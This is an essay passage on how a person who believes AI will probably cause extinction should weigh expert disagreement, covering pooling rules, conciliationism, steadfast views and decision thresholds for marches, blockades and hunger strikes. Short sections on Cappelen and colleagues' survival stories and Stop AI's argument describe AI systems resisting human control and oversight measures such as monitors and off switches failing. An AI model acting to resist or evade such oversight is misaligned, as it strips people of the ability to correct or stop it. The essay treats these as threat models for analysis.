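To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

If a protester puts the probability of extinction at 90% and an expert puts it at 5%, the average is 47.5%. The protester's odds of extinction are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the expert's are 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. Multiplying the odds gives 9/19, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 0.47/1.47, or about 32%. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 9/19, or about 0.69, which is a probability of about 41%. Both results are lower than the average because the expert's opinion is stronger when measured in odds. She thinks survival is 19 times as likely as extinction, while the protester thinks extinction is only 9 times as likely as survival.

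Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, defend the multiplication rule, which they derive from Bayes' theorem. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating on evidence, and it multiplies your odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of what you have learned. Suppose you think the probability of hearing the expert say q is proportional to q if the claim is true, and to 1 − q if it is false. Then the likelihood ratio is q/(1 − q), which is the expert's own odds.

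The main advantage of multiplication appears when people agree. Easwaran and colleagues use Christensen's example of a doctor who is 97% confident that she has chosen the right dose of a drug. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5%, which seems perverse, since her colleague has just confirmed her answer. Multiplication raises it to about 99.8%.

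Equal weight doesn't determine which rule to use. Easwaran and colleagues think its essential feature is that the result depends only on the credences, not on whose they are. All three rules have this feature, so none of their results would change if the protester were at 5% and the expert at 90%, instead of the reverse.

### Adding nineteen more experts

Now suppose the protester hears from nineteen more experts, all at 5%.

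| Rule | One expert | Twenty experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47.5% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 41% | 6% |
| Multiplication of odds | 32% | Less than one in a trillion trillion |

If she averages all 21 opinions at once, she gets (0.9 + 20 × 0.05)/21, or about 9%. If she instead splits the difference with each expert in turn, she goes from 90% to 47.5%, then to about 26%, and ends up barely above 5%. Easwaran and colleagues count this dependence on order as a fault of averaging. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but here it gives odds of 9 × (1/19)^20, which nobody should believe.

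Multiplication moves the estimate so far towards zero because it treats each report as new evidence. It assumes that if we already knew whether extinction would happen, learning one expert's answer wouldn't help us predict another's. That assumption is false for Goldman's guru and followers, and probably false for researchers who read the same papers.

Easwaran and colleagues suggest correcting for this by raising each person's odds to a power below one. For example, if five people's opinions count as three independent ones, each person's odds get an exponent of 3/5. If the protester's twenty experts count as one independent expert, her estimate ends up at 32%, as before. If they count as two, it ends up at about 2.4%, and if they count as three, about 0.13%. Nobody has measured how many independent opinions a survey of AI researchers contains.

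Even if the experts had reached their judgements independently, the figure shouldn't fall to almost zero. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a coin drawn from an urn in which some coins are fair and the others land heads two thirds of the time. Two people with different evidence about the urn are each 60% confident of heads. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is higher than the chance of heads with any coin in the urn. They should instead combine their opinions about which coin it is, which gives about 63%. Adding more people who think the same would bring the answer closer to two thirds but never past it.

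An expert who says 5% is probably judging how strongly widely shared evidence points to extinction. If twenty experts independently reach that figure, they might convince the protester that the evidence supports a credence of about 5%. She should then adopt that credence, not a far lower one.

### Where everyone started

The multiplication rule also treats 50% as the neutral answer, so anything lower counts as evidence against extinction. That isn't always sensible. In another of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, some friends in Southern California want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny. If one of them says 80%, she has told the others nothing new. When people share a starting point d, the rule for two of them becomes:

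new odds = odds(p) × odds(q) / odds(d)

If everyone would have given extinction a 5% chance before looking into it, an expert whose estimate is still 5% has found nothing that moves her either way. The protester should then stay at 90%, however many such experts she meets. If everyone would have said 1%, the same expert has found some reason for worry, and the protester should rise to about 98%. An expert at 5% can therefore lower the protester's estimate to 32%, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on what we think people would have said before they had any evidence about AI.

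This should give a protester little comfort, because the formula suits people who started from common knowledge and then collected evidence separately. If an expert at 5% has never met the protester's arguments, her estimate may be little evidence of their strength. But if she has studied them and stayed at 5%, she has judged them to be worth almost nothing, and the protester needs to treat this as a disagreement about the arguments. The sceptical forecasters who spent eight weeks debating with worried experts are in the second position.

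### The mean and the median of a survey

Critics of the protesters usually quote the median of a survey. But averaging the estimates with equal weight for every respondent gives the mean, which can be far from the median. Suppose five researchers give extinction estimates of 1%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10%, but the mean is 18.8%, and the researcher at 60% contributes almost two thirds of it. If she raised her estimate to 90%, the mean would rise to 24.8% and the median would stay at 10%.

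The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 looks similar, with a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave large estimates. A protester who averaged her 90% with all the answers would end up at about 18%, since her own estimate would raise the mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

There is a simple argument for the mean, and no similar one for the median. Suppose you think that exactly one of the five researchers has the right probability, and you have no idea which. Then you should give each answer a one in five chance of being right, which makes your own probability of extinction 18.8%, the mean of the five.

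The median changes little if a few people misread the question or type an extra zero, and a small group of campaigners couldn't raise it much by answering 100%. These are good reasons to prefer it if you suspect that the highest answers are careless or insincere. But if you think they are sincere and come from your peers, it is hard to justify ignoring how high they are. A critic who tells the protester to adopt the median therefore needs to explain why the most worried respondents should count for so little.

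One possible defence is that geometric pooling tends to give a result closer to the median. For the five researchers it gives about 9.5%. But that is an argument for geometric pooling, which has its own drawback. If one respondent answers 0%, her odds are zero, so the pooled estimate is also zero, whatever the others answered.

### Deferring to authorities

All these calculations give the protester's own estimate some weight, whereas full deference would give it none. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strong version of deference, the preemption thesis. She holds that when you recognise someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons on the matter, rather than being added to them.

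There is a good argument for this kind of deference, even though it can sound servile. Suppose a radiologist reads scans correctly 95% of the time and you do 60% of the time. If you override her whenever your own reading seems convincing, you will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. You would do better to follow her every time unless you can tell which of her readings are wrong, and you probably can't.

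Full deference is a special case of the last formula. If you treat your own credence as the neutral point, so that d = p, your odds cancel out and you adopt the expert's credence. Easwaran and colleagues say this makes sense when you and the expert start with the same knowledge and she then learns more while you don't. A researcher who knows much more about AI than the protester would fit this description only if she also knows the protester's arguments.

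The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people unable to recognise when an authority says something outrageous, because the authority's word has replaced all their own reasons. A defender of preemption can reply that people choose their authorities beforehand and may stop treating someone as one. But to do this because of what she has just said, they would have to use the reasons they were supposed to have set aside. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh, possibly very strong evidence. On that view, a protester should take a researcher's 5% estimate seriously, but may discount it if the researcher's explanation is that computers can only do what their programmers intend.

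Preemption is also hard to apply when the authorities disagree. A quarter of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The protester can't adopt all these answers, and if she has set aside her own reasons, she has little basis for choosing between them. Adopting the median wouldn't solve this, because a researcher in the middle has no more authority than the others.

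The protester could pool the experts' answers and defer to the result. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), multiplying odds effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own when the opinions are about objective chances, and lay people can sometimes use it to resolve disagreements between experts. But the method is risky when the experts rely on the same evidence. Suppose the protester regards each of two researchers as an authority in Easwaran and colleagues' sense, and both say 5%. Their formula for several experts then puts her at about 0.03%, far below either researcher's estimate, because it assumes that each has separate evidence against extinction.

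A divided group can still have authority on the points where its members agree. Most of the researchers surveyed think extinction is unlikely, and nearly all of those who do would reject an estimate of 90%. If they were better judges of this question than the protester, she would have to give up her 90% estimate, though she still wouldn't know which estimate to adopt instead. But nobody has shown that they are, so the case for deference is much stronger on the narrower technical questions where they mostly agree.

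### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism too. Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that if peers who disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it, then peers who disagree about conciliationism should suspend belief in conciliationism. Dixon adds that a better defence won't help, because peers will almost certainly dispute one of its premises. A protester might conclude that she can ignore the view.

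Justin replies that the argument depends on treating belief as all or nothing. If conciliation means averaging credences, disagreement needn't lead to suspending judgment. Suppose eight of ten philosophers are 80% confident in conciliationism and the other two are 10% confident. The average is 66%, so a conciliationist who adopted it would still think the view more likely true than false.

This shows only that a conciliationist could apply the view to itself without having to give it up. Justin's example works only if most philosophers favour the view, and Justin reports that its reception has been largely negative. Elga instead exempts conciliationism from its own advice, on the ground that any basic method for forming beliefs must presuppose its own correctness. That removes the contradiction, but a protester could fairly ask why she may not also exempt her own method of assessing AI risk.

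Even if she had doubts about conciliationism, she would still have to lower her estimate from 90%. Suppose she is 60% confident that she should average with the twenty experts, which would put her at 9%, and 40% confident that she may keep her estimate at 90%. One rough way to allow for both is to weight each result by her confidence in it, which gives 0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 90%, or about 41%.

Justin also points out that rejecting conciliation altogether creates a problem beyond cases of disagreement. Disagreement is one kind of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your own thinking is. Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that she is flying high enough to risk oxygen shortage. Pilots short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. She should surely doubt her answer, even if it is correct. Someone who thinks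 disagreement should never change our confidence needs to explain how it differs from the pilot's evidence about her altitude.

### Whether it throws away the original evidence

Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation makes the original evidence irrelevant. In one of his examples, which Christensen retells, two peers share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and gives 20%, while the other gives 80%. If they split the difference, both arrive at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far when only one made a mistake. In another version, the evidence still supports 20%, but the peers give 70% and 90% and settle on 80%. Although they have followed the rule, their shared credence is as badly supported as before.

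Christensen accepts that these people may end up with unreasonable beliefs. He denies that conciliationism implies otherwise, because it describes the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and can't repair every earlier mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Jack hears a bump in the night and decides, without good reason, that there is an intruder in the house. He searches upstairs and finds nobody. Given his belief, he is right to infer that the intruder is downstairs, but his belief that there is an intruder is still unreasonable.

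How far a protester should move depends partly on what the evidence about AI supports. If it supports an estimate of 5%, a protester who moves from 90% to 47.5% has responded correctly to one expert's disagreement, but she should have moved further because she misread the evidence. Two organisers who start at 90% and 99% don't make their estimate any more reasonable by agreeing on 94.5%.

Suppose instead that the evidence supports 90% and the protester read it correctly. A bystander who had studied the evidence herself and then heard both the protester's estimate and the expert's could reasonably stay well above the midpoint of 47.5%, since one of the two agrees with her. Christensen thinks the protester should still go down to about the midpoint, because her opinion can confirm the bystander's reading of the evidence but can't serve as a check on her own. He compares this to a drug trial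 in which one participant has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that impairs algebra. The participant then has a strong reason to doubt her answer to an algebra problem, while an observer who has solved the same problem can ignore that chance. On this view, a protester who was right all along would have to give up almost half her confidence. Christensen doesn't count this as a failure of rationality, since she would be responding properly to misleading evidence.

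## When a protester may keep a high estimate

On Christensen's view, a protester should lose almost half her confidence if one expert disagrees with her, even if she read the evidence correctly from the start. Steadfast philosophers think this is too much to demand of someone who got it right. They give several arguments, each of which requires something different of her.

### If she weighed the evidence correctly

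Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that when two peers study the same evidence and disagree, the one whose conclusion the evidence better supports may keep it. Philosophers call this the right-reasons view. That peer doesn't have to claim to be the better judge in general, only to have judged better this time, just as a chess player can win a game against an equally skilled opponent.

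Kelly also points out that the number of people who hold an opinion can change for reasons unrelated to its truth. He imagines a tyrant who kills everyone on one side of a philosophical dispute. The survivors all agree, but the arguments are as strong as they were before. The balance of opinion among AI researchers could shift in a similar but milder way if people who fear extinction refuse to work in the field. This is a good reason to ask how a group came to hold its opinions, but not to ignore people whenever they disagree with you.

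The right-reasons view applies only to people with the same evidence. Kelly accepts that if someone has evidence you lack, you should treat their opinion as a sign of what that evidence shows. So rereading the published arguments doesn't entitle a protester to discount the opinion of an engineer who has tested a company's unreleased models.

The view also has a serious practical limit, because a protester may be unable to tell whether it allows her to keep her estimate. Suppose two protesters both put the chance of extinction at 90%. One has weighed the evidence correctly, and the other has overlooked a mistake in an argument she admires. Kelly's view allows the first to keep her estimate and requires the second to lower hers. But both find their reasoning convincing, so neither can tell which of them has overlooked a mistake. Rereading the argument may not help, because the second protester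 can easily miss the mistake again. Kelly admits that we are extremely fallible about what our evidence supports, and replies that "life is difficult".

### If the evidence and the opinions both count

Kelly (2011) defends a more moderate position, the total evidence view, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. On this view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what your peers think of it.

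One of his arguments concerns a protester who has read about AI, put the risk at 70% and not yet heard anyone else's opinion. If opinions alone settled what she should believe, she should believe 70%, because hers is the only opinion she knows of. The same would be true if she had arrived at 60% or 80%. Any estimate by a competent person would then be reasonable simply because she had made it, which can't be right.

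If a protester's estimate of 90% fits the evidence and an expert says 5%, the total evidence view lets her stay above the midpoint of 47.5%. She should still lower her estimate somewhat, and lower it further as she hears from more people who reached low estimates independently. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues against Kelly that even someone whose credence exactly fits the evidence should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Her peer has the same evidence and reasons equally well, so it is hard to see why her own opinion should get more weight.

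Even if Kelly is right, the protester needs evidence strong enough to support a very high estimate after she has taken into account what many researchers think of it. She still has to judge the strength of that evidence herself.

### If she trusts her own judgement

The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2010 that you can't treat yourself as a mere measuring instrument, like one of Christensen's two watches. You can judge from the outside how reliable a watch or another person is, but you have to use your own judgement to do it. When you decide that a peer is wrong, your reason is whatever convinced you of your own view, not the fact that you hold it. Enoch still thinks disagreement should often lower your confidence, but he denies that you must always give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

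A protester could accept all this and still have to lower her estimate a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to arguments from self-trust. The first is that she also relies on her own judgement when she concludes that the researchers are her peers and that they disagree with her. The second is that if self-trust were enough to justify resisting a peer, it would seem to justify a novice in resisting an expert.

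Jennifer Lackey agrees with Christensen about the restaurant bill but not about every disagreement. In an example that the encyclopedia quotes, a colleague tells her that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. She thinks she should keep her belief and conclude that something is wrong with him, because her belief was extremely well justified before he spoke and she knows more about her own state of mind than about his. She can tell that she is alert and sincere, so if one of them is badly confused, it is probably him.

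Lackey's view would let a protester dismiss a researcher who says that no computer will ever beat a person at chess, but it gives little reason to dismiss one who puts the risk of extinction at 5%. A forecast about machines that don't exist yet is far less certain than 2 + 2 = 4, and an estimate of 5% doesn't suggest that the researcher is drunk or joking.

### If the evidence allows more than one estimate

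Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. In Kelly's example, you are 70% confident of something, a peer is slightly less confident, and each of you already thought the other's credence would be reasonable too. When you learn that you disagree, it is hard to see why either of you should have to change your credence. This is most plausible for small differences, but the protester needs it to justify keeping a credence of 90% when a peer's is 5%.

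It might do so if people can reasonably start from different places. Suppose a sceptic begins with a 1% credence in extinction and a protester with 50%. They agree that the evidence about AI is nine times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies her odds by nine:

Sceptic: 1/99 × 9 = 9/99, a probability of about 8%

Protester: 1/1 × 9 = 9/1, a probability of 90%

They have interpreted the evidence in exactly the same way and still differ by about 82 percentage points. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people who update by Bayes' theorem cannot knowingly disagree if they start with the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. But as Kelly notes, the proof does not apply to people who start with different probabilities.

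The question is then whether 50% was a reasonable starting point. Some Bayesians accept any starting point that obeys the rules of probability. That standard lets the protester stay at 90%, but it also lets someone who started at one in a billion remain almost certain that AI is safe. And if 5% and 90% are both reasonable responses to the evidence, as permissivism allows, she can't accuse a researcher at 5% of misreading it.

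### Four ways to survive

Most of these arguments help a protester only if her reasons are good. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to check them one step at a time. They describe four safeguards that might prevent AI from destroying humanity:

- Technical plateau: researchers never manage to build extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy us.
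- Oversight: some of these systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

AI destroys humanity only if all four safeguards fail. To get the probability of doom, we multiply the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the result is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.5^4, or about 6%. So two people who differ only moderately about each safeguard can reach probabilities of doom that differ by a factor of about ten.

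If we assume that all four safeguards are equally reliable, we can also work backwards from an overall estimate to the chance of success it implies for each one.

| Overall probability of doom | Chance that each safeguard works |
|---|---|
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

Raising an estimate from 10% to 60% takes some pessimism about each safeguard, but raising it from 60% to 90% takes much more, because the protester has to think that every safeguard is almost sure to fail. Her position is easier to defend if her 90% is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is. Both plateaus have then already failed, and she can give alignment and oversight about a 5% chance each of working and still keep her estimate at 90%.

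Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for pessimism about every safeguard. Powerful AI might not require a great breakthrough, since millions of systems with human-level abilities could be dangerous enough. A ban is difficult because each country and company gains by continuing to develop AI. AI systems might compete with people for resources or resist their control. Oversight relies on measures such as human monitors and off switches, which sometimes fail.

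These are good reasons to reject an estimate near zero. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us. To keep the overall risk below 5%, you must also think there is at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work if neither plateau does. But they don't show that each safeguard has less than a 3% chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues see some hope that an accident would lead to a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. They conclude only that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

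The safeguards could also fail together. If countries can't agree on a ban because they are racing each other, their companies will probably rush their safety work too. This makes it less extreme to expect alignment and oversight to fail once a ban has failed. But the list may leave out a safeguard. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of working would halve everyone's estimate.

A protester should be careful about quoting these numbers as estimates of extinction this century. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom, and they consider outcomes over a few thousand years. Even a small yearly risk adds up over that time, which is one of their main reasons for doubting that oversight would work.

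### The argument for more than 99%

Stop AI justified its figure in a press release on the grounds that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction. One reader objected that a lack of proof on the other side doesn't make you right. The lack of proof may be a reason not to build AGI, but it doesn't make extinction 99% likely.

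The organiser who defended the figure admitted that the press release had made a leap, and gave a longer argument. In outline:

1. AGI would be machinery that modifies and maintains itself, and it would go on operating throughout our environment.
2. Machinery like this keeps having failures and side effects that nobody foresaw, and these build up over time.
3. No control system could predict and correct enough of them.
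4. Machines need different conditions from people, including temperatures and chemicals that would kill us. The machine parts that survive and get copied are those whose effects on the environment suit machines.
5. The environment therefore eventually becomes lethal to people, whatever goals the AGI has.

Some readers denied that failures would build up. One pointed out that failures in highly automated semiconductor factories don't build up to the point of killing everyone inside, because people and machines notice and correct errors. Another argued that a capable AGI would find ways to make itself less likely to fail. For example, it could divide control among many separate agents so that the others could stop one that went wrong. The organiser replied that the agents might not fail independently, since one could take over another.

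The argument holds only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink too quickly. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total can never exceed 2%, however long the machines last.

Critics also doubted the claim about control. The organiser argued that a system can't prevent failures it can't simulate. One reader answered that you don't have to simulate something to reason about it. Even a proof that control can never be perfect would not be enough, because people could survive under imperfect control. When the organiser wrote, collaborators were still trying to turn this part of the argument into mathematics.

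Natural selection among machines is a serious possibility, but people might be able to influence which machines get copied. The reader who mentioned the factories suggested that people could do this by how they design AI systems and what institutions they set up. The reader also noted that respected scientists often get evolutionary arguments wrong, and doubted that anyone could justify 99% confidence.

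### Why 60% is easier to defend than 99%

The organiser thought that if nobody can find a fault in an argument's premises or logic, it is rational to accept its conclusion, even if it sounds extreme. But an argument can have a fault that nobody has found. Suppose a protester is 98% sure of each of five steps, and a mistake in one wouldn't make a mistake in another more likely. She should then be only about 90% sure that all five are correct (0.98^5 ≈ 0.90).

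That leaves a 10% chance that the argument is unsound. To find her overall estimate, she also has to ask how likely extinction would be in that case:

P(extinction) = P(sound) × P(extinction if sound) + P(unsound) × P(extinction if unsound)

Suppose a protester is 90% confident that her argument is sound, and that extinction is certain if it is sound and 10% likely if it isn't. (The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10% in the December 2024 round, up from 5% in 2023.) Her estimate is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%. To stay at 99%, she would have to think extinction 90% likely even if her argument were unsound.

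If a protester would fall back on the same 10% were her argument unsound, an estimate of 99% means she sees only about a 1% chance that it is unsound. At 60%, she allows a 44% chance, so she can admit that clever people have raised objections she can't fully answer. Even if she thought the argument as likely to be wrong as right, her estimate would be 55%, still more than five times the survey median.

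### Yudkowsky and Lewis on modesty

A protester at 55% or 60% still disagrees with most experts, and people who worry about AI have long argued over whether this should bother her. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacks what he calls "modest epistemology", the view that you should seldom trust your own reasoning over that of experts or the majority. He thinks you should ask instead whether the experts have the knowledge and incentives to get a particular question right. One of his examples is his partner's winter depression. The usual light boxes hadn't helped enough, so he filled their home with far more lights, and he reports that this worked. He thinks nobody had properly tested the idea because researchers had little to gain from doing so.

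Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, published a defence of epistemic modesty in the same year. He thinks your own impression of the arguments should count for almost nothing on most questions, and that you should adopt the view experts would agree on under ideal conditions. He distinguishes how things look to you from what you should think all things considered. A protester who followed him could say that extinction looks 90% likely to her but her credence is 15% once she allows for what everyone else thinks.

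A protester has good reason to ask Yudkowsky's question about incentives, since nobody rewards AI researchers for accurate estimates of extinction. But bad incentives only show that the researchers' estimates may be poor, and her own could be worse. Yudkowsky's lighting experiment was also cheap and he could soon see whether it worked, whereas she can't test a claim about extinction that way.

Lewis's rule is safer for most people on most questions, though it is hard to apply when experts are as divided as they are about AI. It could also leave a group with nobody to notice when the experts are wrong. Lewis's distinction between independent impressions and all-things-considered credences reduces that danger, because the protester can still tell people how the arguments look to her. But if people report their all-things-considered credences as if they were independent impressions, others will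 count the same opinions several times.

People who favor epistemic modesty often object that a crank could defend himself just as Yudkowsky does. Yudkowsky answers that a dreamer may wrongly believe she is awake, but this doesn't stop people who are awake from knowing that they are. He may be right about people who are awake, but the protester doesn't know whether she is like them or like the dreamer.

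### Changing a credence without giving up a belief

Jackson (2021), in *Dilemmas, Disagreement, and Dualism*, proposes a compromise in which you respond to a peer's disagreement by changing your credence but not your belief. She thinks that people have both beliefs and credences, and that neither is just a form of the other. To believe something is to take it to be true, while a credence measures how strongly the evidence supports it. Jackson compares belief and credence to a painter's roller and detail brush, which are useful for different parts of the same job.

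One reason people may keep their beliefs when a peer disagrees is that beliefs are too coarse for compromise. If you believe that AI will cause extinction and a peer has suspended judgement, there is no attitude halfway between yours and hers. But if your credence is 90% and hers is 50%, you can both move to 70%. Jackson also cites evidence that a group of researchers is more likely to reach the truth in the long run if its members hold diverse opinions. She thinks people can preserve this benefit by keeping their beliefs, without being dogmatic about their credences.

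A protester might welcome this, since it is easier to campaign on a belief than on a probability. If her credence fell from 90% to 70%, she could still believe that AI will cause extinction without much strain. But averaging her original 90% with the estimates of twenty experts at 5% would leave her at about 9%, and it is hard to understand someone who says that AI will kill everyone but probably won't. She would do better to believe something that fits her new credence, such as that AI companies are taking a serious risk with everyone's lives.

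Keeping the belief also wouldn't settle how she should act on it. Jackson points out that a driver buying insurance needs to consider how likely an accident is, not just that she is undecided about whether she will have one. Similarly, a protester deciding whether to block a gate should use the credence she has after taking account of the disagreement.

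## How strong a belief each kind of protest needs

Blocking a door requires more confidence that AI is dangerous than handing out leaflets does. Even a small chance of helping can make an act worth doing if it takes little effort and does little harm, but an act that hurts people needs a stronger case. Decision theory can be used to estimate roughly how much stronger.

### The action threshold

Let p be a protester's extinction estimate, r the share of that risk she expects her act to remove, L the loss if everyone dies, and C the harm the act does. On average the act prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it does more good than harm in expectation if

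p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the action threshold, the lowest credence at which the act would be justified:

p > C / (r × L)

Let L be 8 billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today. Then p has to be the chance of extinction within their lifetimes, so a protester can't directly use Stop AI's figure of more than 99%, because it has no deadline.

Now suppose r is one in a billion, as it would be, for example, if an act had a one in ten million chance of bringing about a policy that removes 1% of the risk. Someone who puts p at 5% should then expect the act to save 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 lives, while someone who puts it at 90% should expect 7.2. The dispute about p changes the result 18-fold, but r could easily be a thousand times larger or smaller, because nobody knows whether the chance of bringing about such a policy is closer to one in ten thousand or one in ten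 billion.

To get a threshold we also need a figure for C. Suppose a blockade keeps 300 employees out of their office for two hours. Someone with 40 years left to live has about 350,000 hours, so the 600 lost hours amount to about 0.0017 lives. This crude estimate understates C by leaving out police time and the chance that somebody gets hurt, but overstates it by counting each hour of delay as an hour of life lost.

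| Share of the risk removed (r) | Expected lives saved at 5% | Expected lives saved at 90% | Threshold for the blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 400 | 7,200 | 0.00002% |
| One in a billion | 0.4 | 7.2 | 0.02% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0004 | 0.0072 | 21% |
| Minus one in a billion | −0.4 | −7.2 | None |

In the last row the blockade backfires, perhaps by making a law against dangerous AI less likely. No credence in extinction can then justify it, and a higher p makes it worse. A critic at 5% should expect it to cause 0.4 deaths, and a protester at 90% should expect it to cause 7.2. So the people most afraid of extinction have the most reason to check that their protests help.

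A protester will seldom know whether r is positive, so she has to average over the possibilities. If she thinks a blockade has a 60% chance of removing one billionth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding as much, her r is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 billionths. If backfiring would add twice as much risk as success would remove, r is 0.6 − 0.8, or minus 0.2 billionths, even though the blockade will probably help.

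### When a lower estimate changes the decision

Conciliation changes what a protester should do only when the threshold for acting lies between her own estimate and the pooled one. Averaging her 90% with twenty experts at 5% would leave her at about 9%. If the blockade removes a billionth of the risk, both figures are far above the threshold of 0.02%, so she could accept conciliationism in full and still have the same reason to go. If the blockade backfires, she shouldn't go at either figure.

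Her estimate does matter if r is one in a trillion, which puts the threshold at 21%. She should go if her estimate is 90% and stay home if it is 9%. Hearing from a single expert wouldn't change the decision, since all three pooling rules would leave her estimate above 30%.

A fall from 90% to 9% can change the decision only if r is within a particular tenfold range, which for this blockade is about 0.24 to 2.4 trillionths. If she can't estimate r to within a factor of a thousand, she would probably do better to study what protests achieve than to further refine her estimate of the probability of extinction.

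### A march, a hunger strike and a blocked door

A lawful march has the lowest threshold of the three because it does little harm. If one person gives up three hours to join and her presence removes only one hundred-billionth of the risk, the threshold is about 0.01%. Even the sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had a median above that, at 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Whether a marcher's credence is 5% or 90% therefore hardly matters. She mainly needs to believe that the march helps its cause more than it harms it.

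A hunger strike is different because the striker may die. If she would fast to the death, C is about one life, not counting her family's grief. With r at one in a billion, the threshold is 12.5%, so the strike is justified if p is 90% but not if it is 9%. This is the clearest case of a protest that is sensitive to p. But if r is ten times smaller, the threshold rises to 125%, and she shouldn't strike even if she is certain of extinction. She would therefore also need good evidence about r, and it is hard to see how she could get it.

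The blockade falls between the other two in harm, and its threshold is low for most positive values of r. But it is hard to assess because r may be negative. The march and the hunger strike could also backfire, but they don't stop anybody from getting to work, so the public has less reason to resent them. The case for a blockade therefore depends more on evidence about how people react to disruption than on the protester's extinction estimate. It also depends on the rights of the people being blocked, which the formula doesn't include.

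### Whether disruption helps a cause

Most of the recent evidence comes from climate protests. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, point out that "counterproductive" can mean four things. A protest might turn the public against its demand or against the movement, or lead governments to reject the demand or crack down on protest. A campaign can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

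Laboratory experiments give the most discouraging results. In the six experiments in *Activist’s Dilemma*, people gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of the six, they also supported the movement's central cause less.

Later experiments found that people can dislike the protesters without caring less about the problem. Nylund and colleagues ran two preregistered surveys in Australia that showed people a short news story about either moderate or extreme climate protests. According to Climatebase's *The Climate Activist’s Dilemma*, the extreme tactics made readers less willing to join or donate to the group, but more worried about climate change and more willing to act on it. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that the researchers plan to test whether people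 react differently when the target seems to deserve the protest. The answer would matter for AI protesters, who usually block the company they oppose, not commuters.

The political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt looked at support for the protesters' specific demand separately from attention to their issue. She had one group read a news article about a disruptive protest, either a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain, and compared their answers with those of people who hadn't read one. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports that the readers were 10 to 19% more likely to name climate change as a major issue. But those who read about the blockade, which was a protest against new motorways, became more likely to support building them. Vandeweerdt says the backlash was much smaller than the gain in attention. Whether the attention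 is worth the backlash depends on what the protesters need. A group that wants a ban on AGI could get more people talking about AI but fewer supporting a ban.

Studies of real campaigns find less harm, and often less effect of any kind. Berglund and colleagues used surveys and three years of newspaper coverage to study Just Stop Oil, a small British group that threw soup at a Van Gogh and interrupted Wimbledon. It got more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, though much of it was hostile. The *Daily Mail* used "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles mentioning the group. The researchers found that Just Stop Oil had made politicians address new oil and gas licences without turning the public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero policies. They found its effect on support for the climate movement and on state repression harder to judge.

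Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, studied 14 waves of protest in the United States between 2017 and 2022. They tracked opinion before and after each wave began, and compared counties with more protests to counties with fewer. The protests caused a lot of activity online but had minimal effects on opinion, voting or legislation, except for the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd. Protests generally caused no political backlash unless they became violent. An earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, reports that online attention returned to normal within two weeks. The first Women's March drew over 4 million people and still didn't consistently change political attitudes.

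This is discouraging for anyone planning a blockade of about twenty people. But comparing counties can't detect an effect that reaches the whole country through the news, which is how such a small blockade would have to work. Gethin and Pons also think the Black Lives Matter result suggests that protests which break the rules have more impact than orderly ones. It is only one case, though, and George Floyd's death might have changed opinion without any protests.

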